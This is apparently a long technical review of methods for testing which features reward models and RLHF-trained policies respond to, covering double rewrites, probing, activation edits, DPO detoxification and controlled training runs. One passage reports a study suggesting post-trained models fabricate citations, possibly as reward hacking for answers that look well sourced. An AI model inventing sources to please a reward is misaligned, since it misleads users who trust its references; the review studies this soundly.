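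Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. When they asked a smaller model whether a patient could manage at home, paraphrasing that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing that altered 60% changed 14%. They then repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice with this baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The comparison can still detect large effects. When they asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

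The same check would work on a reward model. It is most useful for measures that count changes in either direction, such as how often an edit reverses the model's preference, because random effects of wording inflate these counts. Those effects largely cancel in an average treatment effect, since some raise the score and others lower it.

Side effects distort the average when they push scores in one direction. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used for rewriting, nearly always corrected typos without being asked. Using several editing models, as Wang and colleagues did in their automated search, doesn't help if they all make the same change.

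### A rewrite compared with its own rewrite

Typos can be added to the earlier example of 200 responses, in which the scorer rewards politeness and ignores exclamation marks. Each of the 100 responses with marks now also contains typos that lower its score by 0.5 points. The rewriter adds or removes the marks as instructed, leaves politeness alone and always fixes typos. These are the mean scores:

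| Responses | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with marks | 1.1 | 1.6 (marks removed, typos fixed) | 1.6 (marks restored) |
| 100 without marks | 0.6 | 0.6 (marks added) | 0.6 (marks removed) |

The first group's original mean was 1.6 before the typos reduced it to 1.1. The naive difference is therefore 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5.

The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its first rewrite, subtracting the score of the version without exclamation marks from the score of the version with them. This gives 1.1 − 1.6 = −0.5 for the first group and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second. The average over all 200 responses is −0.25. Politeness no longer distorts the result, since each response is as polite as its rewrite, but the scorer now appears to penalise exclamation marks because the rewrites that removed them also removed typos, which it does penalise.

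The double-rewrite estimate compares only the two rewrites, neither of which has typos. It is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0 for the first group and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second, so the average is 0, the true effect.

If the scorer did add 0.2 points for exclamation marks, the naive difference would be 0.7 and the double-rewrite estimate would be 0.2. The single-rewrite estimate would be −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

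In general, let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. RATE computes a difference δ for each response:

δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature

δ = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

The average of δ over responses with the feature estimates the ATT, the average over those without it estimates the ATU, and the average over all responses estimates the ATE. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues only about $60.

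### The two assumptions

To see when the side effects cancel, divide a response's properties into the feature w, the properties Z that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and the properties ξ that it may change, such as spelling. RATE assumes that ξ has the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the rewriter added the feature or removed it. It also assumes that the score is a sum,

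r = a(w, Z) + b(ξ)

so the value of good spelling does not depend on whether the feature is present. For a response that has the feature, the expected difference is then

E[δ] = (a(1, Z) + E[b(ξ)]) − (a(0, Z) + E[b(ξ)]) = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)

This equals the true effect because y(1) and y(0) share the original spelling, so its contribution to the score also cancels. The same argument applies to responses without the feature. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

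The first assumption fails if the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose exclamation marks have no effect on the score, but the rewriter inserts a friendly phrase that raises the score by 0.3 points whenever it adds them, and deletes the phrase whenever it removes them. The double-rewrite estimate of the marks' effect is then 0.3 instead of 0.

It also fails if side effects accumulate. Suppose each rewrite shortens the response a little, which lowers its score by 0.1 points. Among responses that originally had marks, the version with marks has been rewritten twice and the version without them once, so the ATT is 0.1 too low. Among the other responses, the version without marks is the one rewritten twice, so the ATU is 0.1 too high. If the two groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the ATE.

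The assumption about the sum fails if the scorer penalises exclamation marks only in responses with typos, perhaps because the combination looks careless. If the penalty is 0.4 points, the true ATE in the example is −0.2, since half of the responses have typos. The RATE estimate would be 0 because none of the rewrites has typos. More generally, RATE measures the feature's effect in the rewriter's prose, which may be cleaner than the text the scorer is normally given.

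Reber and colleagues' published samples include both successes and failures. In one sample, the original response asks what the phrase "task rabbit" means. When told to make the sentiment positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the company TaskRabbit. Comparing only this rewrite with the original would attribute the whole 0.031-point rise in reward to positive sentiment. The second rewrite made the sentiment negative but kept the explanation, and the two rewrites' rewards differed by only 0.014 points.

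Another sample describes what a degree in criminal justice prepares students to do. GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree is "unable to" prepare them for this, and the second rewrite restored the claim. The rewrites' scores differed by 0.070, about five times as much as in the other sample, but this difference probably measures the penalty for a false answer. A third rewrite would not help, because the truth of the answer changes each time the sentiment does.

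The feature does not meaningfully apply to some texts. For example, two rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and used only datasets where the feature applied to every text. They also compared the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites. The two sets of scores should match because both versions have the same value of the feature, so a shift between them shows that rewriting has changed something else.

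### Tests of RATE

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed features whose true effect they knew. In one experiment, the feature was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a public reward model. One review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great to see some", which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It was" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect.

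Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the correction works when the rewriter reliably repairs a defect, but RATE was designed for that case.

Another experiment used a sentiment classifier as the scorer and length as the feature. The researchers drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate rose steeply because the classifier gives positive reviews high scores. Both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not. A similar experiment varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The estimated effect of helpfulness,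 which should raise the reward, stayed positive and roughly constant.

They then applied RATE to public reward models. The naive differences were much larger than RATE's estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that this model improved less on length than the naive difference indicates, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

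Eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, published with their scores, illustrate the shrinkage. The single-rewrite difference is positive for all eight and averages 0.019. The double-rewrite difference is positive for five and negative for three, and averages 0.002. Several of the originals are informal and carelessly punctuated, so tidier writing probably explains part of the single-rewrite difference. Eight answers are too few to estimate the model's length bias.

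Length, however, is hard to test with this method. The instruction was to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is literally impossible. The result depends on how much text the rewriter adds and whether it adds information or padding. If naturally long answers have 150 more words than short ones and the rewriter adds only 30, the estimate will be smaller than the naive difference even without confounding. The finding therefore weakens the case for a large length bias in these models but does not show that they would ignore an extra 150 words.

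### When people dislike what the scorer tolerates

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created their response pairs with RATE's double rewrite but seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, and found that reward models rely too much on such features.

The experiment used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer to each question, rewrote it to amplify the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Because every pair starts from an ordinary answer and adds the feature, the comparison is closest to the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU). Four reward models scored the two rewrites, and three people chose the one they preferred.

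The researchers found that the reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority favoured it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. But the models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did about as often. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

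These results do not contradict RATE's, because Reber and colleagues measure how far the score moves, while Bharadwaj and colleagues measure whether it moves in the direction people want. A scorer that ignored length would favour the longer version about half the time, so it would still disagree with people, who reject that version in two thirds of cases. The rate of 60.1% is compatible with a small length effect, because the margin of error for a single model on 100 pairs is about ten points. With jargon, the reward models chose the version that had more of it slightly less than half the time, so they disagreed with people because they penalised jargon too rarely.

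The two papers also tested different reward models on different texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues' models were all trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that dataset, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

The human votes on length were noisy, which makes the gap between models and people harder to interpret. The published agreement rate was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. This implies that all three people agreed on only about one length pair in six. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, with more than half of the votes unanimous, but those voters were the paper's own authors, who had designed the test and regarded vagueness as a flaw.

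The rewrites isolate some features better than others. GPT-4o had instructions to change nothing else when it rewrote for length or structure, but not when it rewrote for jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In the paper's example of added length, a short sentence about exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, "cortisol levels" and "cardiovascular system functionality". A preference between these two sentences could be due to jargon or detail as much as length. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy, presumably because of a copying error in the appendix.

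Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but only the reductions for jargon and vagueness were statistically significant. For length, the fine-tuned models chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often, but disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval for the change from −17.8 to +11.0. Choosing the longer version less often doesn't reduce disagreement on pairs where most people preferred the longer version.

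### Counting reversed preferences

Some tests count how often an edit changes which of two responses the reward model prefers, rather than averaging changes in score. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses to one prompt. They use GPT-4o to make the preferred response worse, or the other one better, on each of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness. They call an edit that reverses the preference a counterfactual explanation and one that leaves it unchanged a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which its edits reverse the preference.

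They applied this method to three OpenAssistant reward models. On conversations about harmful requests, the only model trained on harmlessness data was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding an answer, which supports the method. The edits also showed that when a user asked about betting on dog fights, making the preferred response disrespectful or adding incorrect information wrongly raised its reward.

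A flip rate depends on both the size of an effect and how close the original scores were. An edit worth 0.5 points reverses a lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 2, so the same attribute can appear important in one dataset and unimportant in another. Jiang and colleagues also use single rewrites, so every result includes the effect of GPT-4o's general tidying. This tidying would make it easier to improve a response than to worsen it. The tests by He and colleagues fit this pattern. In eight of nine combinations of explainer and reward model, adding the suggested feature raised the reward more often than removing it lowered the reward. A real difference between the ATU and the ATT could also produce this result.

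A test that adds fixed text doesn't need a rewriter. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of responses. They compared the same response with two different prefixes. They also put different prefixes on the better and worse responses to see whether the reward model still picked the better one.

One reward model was trained on answers from a legal advice forum, with readers' votes as the preferences. It scored a response higher with the prefix "I am a woman." than with no prefix 98.8% of the time. But "I am a man." also scored higher than no prefix 93% of the time, so much of the effect may come from adding any personal statement. Comparing the two prefixes directly isolates gender better, and "woman" scored higher than "man" in about 90% of cases.

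These percentages measure how consistent the preference is, but even a tiny bonus could produce them if it were always present. The other test gives a better idea of the bonus's size. With no prefixes, the model picked the better response 79% of the time. That fell to 61% when only the worse response began with "I am a woman.", so the prefix often outweighed the difference in quality.

The preference probably came from the training data. The underlying language models preferred different prefixes before reward training, but they all favoured "woman" after training on forum data. Models trained on Anthropic's machine-written responses preferred no prefix. The test shows that a reward model can react to a stated identity, but not how often it does, because few real responses begin with such a prefix.

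### From the scorer to the policy

If a double-rewrite test has none of these problems, a clear effect shows that the scorer responds to the feature on the texts tested, but not that a policy trained on the scorer has learned the feature. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to the language model trained on it.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, examined both the scorer and the policy. They first collected pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and had a language model change the responses' lengths while keeping the meaning. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of these edits reversed a reference reward model's preference. This figure is hard to interpret because the edits also included paraphrases and changes of format. The study had no baseline for how often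 paraphrasing a response without changing its length reverses the preference.

They then trained policies from the same starting model with different reward models. One existing reward model gave clearly higher scores to longer responses, but the policy trained on it wrote responses of almost the same average length as the starting model's (0.6% shorter). An investigator who had tested only the reward model would probably have predicted that training would make responses longer.

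Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned this reward model on edited pairs whose two responses were about equally long, then trained a second policy on the fine-tuned model. The second policy's responses were 45% shorter than those of the policy trained on the original reward model, and it won 33% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, compared with 28% for the first policy. The reward model therefore affected length, even though the first policy's responses had not changed in length during training. The original reward model's preference for longer responses may have offset some other pressure towards short ones, or the fine-tuning may have introduced a preference for brevity. Applying the double-rewrite test to both reward models would help distinguish these explanations.

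## Evidence from inside the model

Rewriting a response nearly always changes more than one of its features. An investigator with the model's weights can instead leave the text unchanged and alter the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from the text. Each layer produces one long list of activations per token. Finding a feature in the activations is much easier than showing that the model's output depends on it.

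### Contained information and used information

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. If a probe can distinguish responses with and without exclamation marks, the activations contain that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats the standard caution that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. It cites earlier work in which probes recovered the correct answer from models that wrote a wrong one.

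In a reward model, the last step is usually linear, which makes the distinction exact. A list of weights w, the reward head, turns the final activations h into the score:

r = w · h + b

Let p be a unit vector in activation space. A response's position along p is p · h, which contributes (w · p)(p · h) to the score. A probe tests only whether p · h varies with the feature. Suppose exclamation marks raise p · h by 2. They add 0.6 points through this direction if w · p is 0.3, but nothing if w · p is 0, however accurately the probe detects them.

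No such formula exists for earlier layers, because later layers can transform or ignore what they receive. The investigator has to remove the information and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, which predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any damage to the activations can lower accuracy.

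BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before the deletions, an easy task because it could see the words. These are three of the six properties tested:

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
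| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

BERT evidently uses part-of-speech information. Its activations also encode where phrases start, but deleting that information at this layer did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and deleting almost any 738 of them ruins the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with the effect of deletion. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the analysis with methods meant to remove the target property more precisely.

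### Probing a policy for the feedback it learned

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to recover the reward from a trained policy's activations. They needed a reward they knew exactly, so they used VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). They trained three small language models to complete film reviews, with a reward equal to a fifth of the summed word ratings, capped at −10 and +10.

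They then trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most. To build a probe, they wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They measured the distance from the neutral word's activations to those of the positive and negative words, and made the distance negative for negative words. The probe is a linear regression that predicts this signed distance from the autoencoders' output. They used its prediction for any other word as an estimate of the reward the policy had learned for that word.

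The estimates matched VADER poorly. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.09 for one model and 0.04 and 0.02 for the others, and only the first was statistically significant. A tau of 0.09 means that the probe and VADER ordered roughly 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But the researchers had supplied the signs in training, so this mainly shows that the activations distinguish pleasant words from unpleasant ones. One probe gave "precious" −0.8, although its VADER rating is 2.7, so either the policy learned the wrong value or the probe's estimate was wrong.

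Marks and colleagues also used DPO to train models to be helpful and harmless, or deliberately toxic. The probe for these models only had to separate favoured from disfavoured text, and it was at least 99.8% accurate. This is weak evidence about what training added, because a language model can represent such differences before preference training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium before any preference training, and it was 94% accurate. The baseline for the VADER probes was a regression with random weights. A more useful baseline would have been the same probe trained on the model from before fine-tuning.

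In the study's intervention, GPT-4 picked out the autoencoder features that seemed related to positive sentiment, and the researchers set them to zero while the policies generated text. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for one policy and from 2.07 to 1.96 for another, and stayed at 1.43 for the third. The first two policies therefore probably use these features a little. The published comparison doesn't include zeroing the same number of unrelated features, so general damage could explain part of the drop.

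### Finding the features that move a reward

This kind of ablation suits a reward model better than a policy because a reward model outputs a single number. Movva and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to preference data, but an investigator can also train one on the reward model's activations. The autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of directions d₁, d₂, …, multiplied by feature values z₁, z₂, …, most of which are zero. To ablate feature j, the investigator subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activation, runs the remaining layers and records the change in reward.

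An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and ablating each one on every text would be slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient ∇r, which gives the reward's sensitivity to small changes in the activation:

change in reward ≈ −zⱼ(dⱼ · ∇r)

The investigator uses the estimates only to choose candidate features, then ablates them one at a time. The texts on which a feature has its largest effects suggest what it represents. The investigator can then write new texts to test that interpretation.

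Suppose a feature seems to represent exclamation marks, and adding exclamation marks to a plain answer raises its score from 3.0 to 3.8. If ablating the feature lowers the higher score to 3.3 and leaves the plain answer's score unchanged, the feature accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8-point increase. The remaining 0.3 may come from other features, since autoencoders often split one property among several, or from the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

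Even a clear result describes only the reward model tested. A model that barely separates chosen from rejected responses may depend on crude cues that a stronger model does not need.

### Deleting a bias from five reward models

Fein and colleagues, whose arithmetic test showed that reward models err in both directions on length, also tried to remove the error. Fein and colleagues averaged the final activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise correct ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p for verbosity. The edit deletes each response's component along p:

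h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, h′ has no component along p. Since h′ feeds directly into the reward head, the edit is equivalent to changing the head's weights from w to w − α(w · p)p. If the scores change, the reward model was using the information along p.

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, before and after the edit:

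| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

For the first four models, the edit had a large effect on the verbose solutions and little effect on the concise ones. This is strong evidence that their scores depended on the deleted component. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance after the edit, so its 84% had come from length rather than from recognising correct arithmetic.

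Hedging gave a similar result. Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Deleting the hedging direction reduced the penalty to less than two points in three models and slightly reversed it in the other two. A preference for answers in certain list positions was harder to remove and fell significantly in only three of the five.

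The edit did not reliably reduce the reward model's tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and measured how often the model adopted it. On arithmetic questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got wrong without a hint, the edit cut its adoption of correct suggestions from 96% to 28%. On questions it had got right, its adoption of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. In other cases both rates fell. The researchers conclude that the direction for agreeing with a user also carries useful information.

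They also found weak correlations, about 0.1 in size, between rewards and how closely a response resembled a particular language model's writing. They argue that no single direction could remove this preference, but their measurements don't clearly support this. After they deleted one direction, a new classifier could barely detect the style in four of the five reward models. They class length as a simple bias, yet in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it was still fairly easy to detect after one deletion.

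### When the deleted direction carries something else

A successful edit can mislead, as the invented scorer that gives 2 points for politeness and ignores exclamation marks shows. Suppose exclamation marks shift its activations by one unit along a direction m, and politeness shifts them by one unit along a perpendicular direction g. The reward head's weights are then 2g.

Of the 100 responses with exclamation marks, 80 are polite, compared with 30 of the 100 without. Subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's gives m + 0.5g, where m is the direction for exclamation marks and g the direction for politeness. Deleting this combined direction changes the scorer's weights from 2g to 1.6g − 0.8m, so the scorer, which had given no points for exclamation marks, now deducts 0.8 points for them. The naive difference in score between the groups falls from 1.0 to exactly 0, which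 makes the edit look as if it removed a bias towards exclamation marks.

Counterfactual pairs would have prevented the error. If the two texts in a pair differ only in punctuation, the subtraction gives m, and deleting m changes nothing because w · m is already zero. Fein and colleagues' hedging direction nearly meets this standard, since the two versions of each answer differ only in the hedging phrase. Their verbosity direction isolates verbosity less well because the verbose solutions also explain more.

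For a test on general instructions, they built a new length direction from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each prompt, which also differ in many ways other than length. Deleting this direction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. But when AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the best of 64 responses, the ones it picked after the edit won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons against the ones it picked before.

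An edit can also produce activations that no text would. With α = 1.5, the formula above reverses the component at half strength instead of deleting it. Fein and colleagues appended a low, medium or high confidence rating to correct answers and tested whether a reward model's preferred rating tracked its own accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, deleting the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 lowered it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even deletion reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13, so those directions had carried information about accuracy.

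Unnatural activations are a greater danger in earlier layers, because all the later layers process them. A change in the score may then reflect a malfunction and be weak evidence about the feature. Random deletions of the same size, as in Elazar and colleagues' control, help detect such malfunctions.

### Editing neurons and reward heads

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons throughout the network. For each of five style features (length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type), it selects the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the feature across 500 examples. It then fixes each one at its median value. This worked better than setting them to zero, perhaps because the median is a value the neuron takes in normal use.

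The researchers had two edited reward models, GRM and FsfairX, pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. With GRM, the share of pairs in which the preferred response had more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and the share in which it was longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. With FsfairX, both shares rose slightly. The FsfairX neurons were also found through their correlation with the features, but fixing them produced no evidence that the model used them. But the test on FsfairX was weaker, because the tuning procedure selected only about 1,900 of its neurons, compared with 21,500 in GRM.

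Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, which the paper takes as a sign that reward models detect spurious features through shallow processing. But the location is weak evidence that those neurons drive the reward, because a language model has to register punctuation early to process text.

The effect on a policy was even smaller. Gemma-2-9b wrote 0.42 exclamation marks per response before training, 0.50 after DPO on GRM's preferences and 0.49 after DPO on the edited model's. Subtracting a simple length penalty from GRM's scores made the policy's responses much shorter but raised the count to 0.66. This resembles what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias shifts the policy towards another. They prove that successful correction, substitution and overcorrection can produce identical scores on the audit texts, even for an auditor who knows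 the true reward.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward head, leaving all activations unchanged. It trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the difference in activations between preferred and rejected responses, with one feature for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. It uses measured differences, such as word counts, and controlled rewrites to train each feature to represent its attribute, while a separate term absorbs changes common to all the rewrites. The features still matched their attributes only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.55 on new data, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

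The edit weakens the head along the direction in which activations vary with an attribute's feature across ordinary responses. On one benchmark, editing along this direction raised accuracy by an average of 15.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the network's own direction for the same feature. The first direction may have worked better because it also includes whatever accompanies the attribute in ordinary text, as m + 0.5g did. This may improve the correction, but it makes the edit weaker evidence that the reward model used the named attribute.

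The benchmark consists of pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8%. The edits evidently removed a misleading influence, but average accuracy was still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with one of these reward models, once using the original version and once using the edited one. Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words per response before training, 331 after training on the original reward and 285 after training on the edited one. The figures for Llama-3.2-3B were 301, 318 and 291. Both policies wrote shorter responses with the edited reward than with the original, which connects the deleted directions to the policies' verbosity. Since the edited reward can combine corrections for several attributes, the comparison does not show how much of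 the change came from correcting for length.

### How preference training lowers toxicity

Research on detoxification has examined the policy's own activations before and after training. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, where each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. They looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as their toxicity probe, and found that many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

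Subtracting the probe's direction in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.45 to 0.25. DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered it to 0.21. DPO barely changed the weights, and the toxic vectors were still there, but the neurons that add them were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had taught the model to bypass these neurons without removing its ability to write toxic text. Reactivating the neurons restored the toxic behaviour.

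The subtraction shows that the direction can affect toxicity, but not that DPO works mainly through those neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this by activation patching. They took the model from before training, set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the probe to their average activity after DPO, and left the rest alone. If these neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO:

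| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and for 2.5% to 17% in the other models, so the first account identified a real but small part of the mechanism. Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activity of neurons throughout the network. Their four groups contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity along the probe's direction, which is just over half of all neurons. Since they picked the groups by this criterion, it is not very surprising that patching all four reproduces the effect, and the small share explained by the 256 neurons is more informative.

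Both studies assume that one direction represents toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could promote toxicity along one and reduce it along another.

The direction may also represent swearing more than hostility. The words closest to the probes are mostly obscenities, and both studies trained their probes on Jigsaw's comments. Yang and colleagues also built a direction without a probe by subtracting the average vector for five friendly words, such as "thanks", from the average for five vulgar or abusive ones. Shifting the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% according to this direction lowered the average toxicity score across the four models from 0.51 to 0.27, while DPO lowered it to 0.22. The score came from Detoxify, which rates profanity as toxic whatever its tone, so a policy that had only learned to avoid swear words could look much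 less toxic. Patching the same neurons and measuring friendly swearing and politely worded insults separately would show which one the training had reduced.

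## Training experiments that plant or remove a feature

The most direct way to find out which part of a model's training led to a behaviour is to train copies of the same starting model, changing only one feature of the data or the reward between them. Any difference between the trained copies beyond chance must then come from that change. Changing a trained model's activations can show how the model produces the behaviour, but not which part of its training led to it.

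Comparing finished models gives much weaker evidence than changing how a model is trained. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve open models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and 56.7% after it. A preference model given only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, favoured the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A reward for answers that look well sourced would explain these results, but post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model asked for sources it does not know may invent them to comply. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible cause and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

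*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, compares four training runs that share the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in the reward. One run receives random rewards, which is a useful control because reinforcement learning can change a model even when the reward contains no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates why some language models improve under random rewards.

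### Two competing features in GPT-2

Cruz and colleagues ran an early controlled study of spurious prompt features in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews. The reward came from a sentiment classifier and favoured positive text if the prompt had the target feature, such as a rating above six, and negative text otherwise. In the task with ratings, the spurious feature was the word "review".

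Most of the 24,576 training prompts had both features or neither, in equal numbers. A share p had only the spurious feature and served as counterexamples, and none had only the target feature. When p was zero, the two features always occurred together, so a policy that relied only on "review" could earn as much reward as one that used the rating.

The researchers therefore tested each policy on four sets of prompts. This table gives the reward that four possible policies would earn on each set:

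| Test prompt | Rewarded text | Follows the rating | Follows "review" | Positive only if both are present | Always negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "8/10 review:" | Positive | High | High | High | Low |
| Neither: "3/10:" | Negative | High | High | High | High |
| Target only: "8/10:" | Positive | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Spurious only: "3/10 review:" | Negative | High | Low | High | High |

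Prompts with both features or neither cannot distinguish the first three policies. High reward on the spurious-only prompts is not enough to show that a policy follows the rating, since two other policies also earn it. The policy that writes positive text only when both features are present is a particular concern because it fits every training prompt, however many counterexamples the data contain, and only the target-only test detects it.

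### Extractability and counterexamples

Cruz and colleagues expected policies to rely on whichever feature was more extractable, meaning easier for the model to detect before reinforcement learning. They measured extractability by minimum description length. A classifier learns to predict from the model whether a feature is present, and the description length is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels and the classifier to someone who already has the texts. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. The spurious feature, "review", needed 117 bits and the target feature, the rating, needed 207, which gives a spurious-to-target ratio of 0.57. A ratio below 1 means that the spurious feature is easier to detect.

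Without any counterexamples, policies earned more reward on the target-only and spurious-only prompts when this ratio was higher. In the task with the highest ratio, 5.64, the policy learned the target feature from data in which the two features never came apart. In three tasks where the spurious feature was easier to detect, the policy needed counterexamples before it earned high reward on the spurious-only prompts:

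| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Rating above six | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
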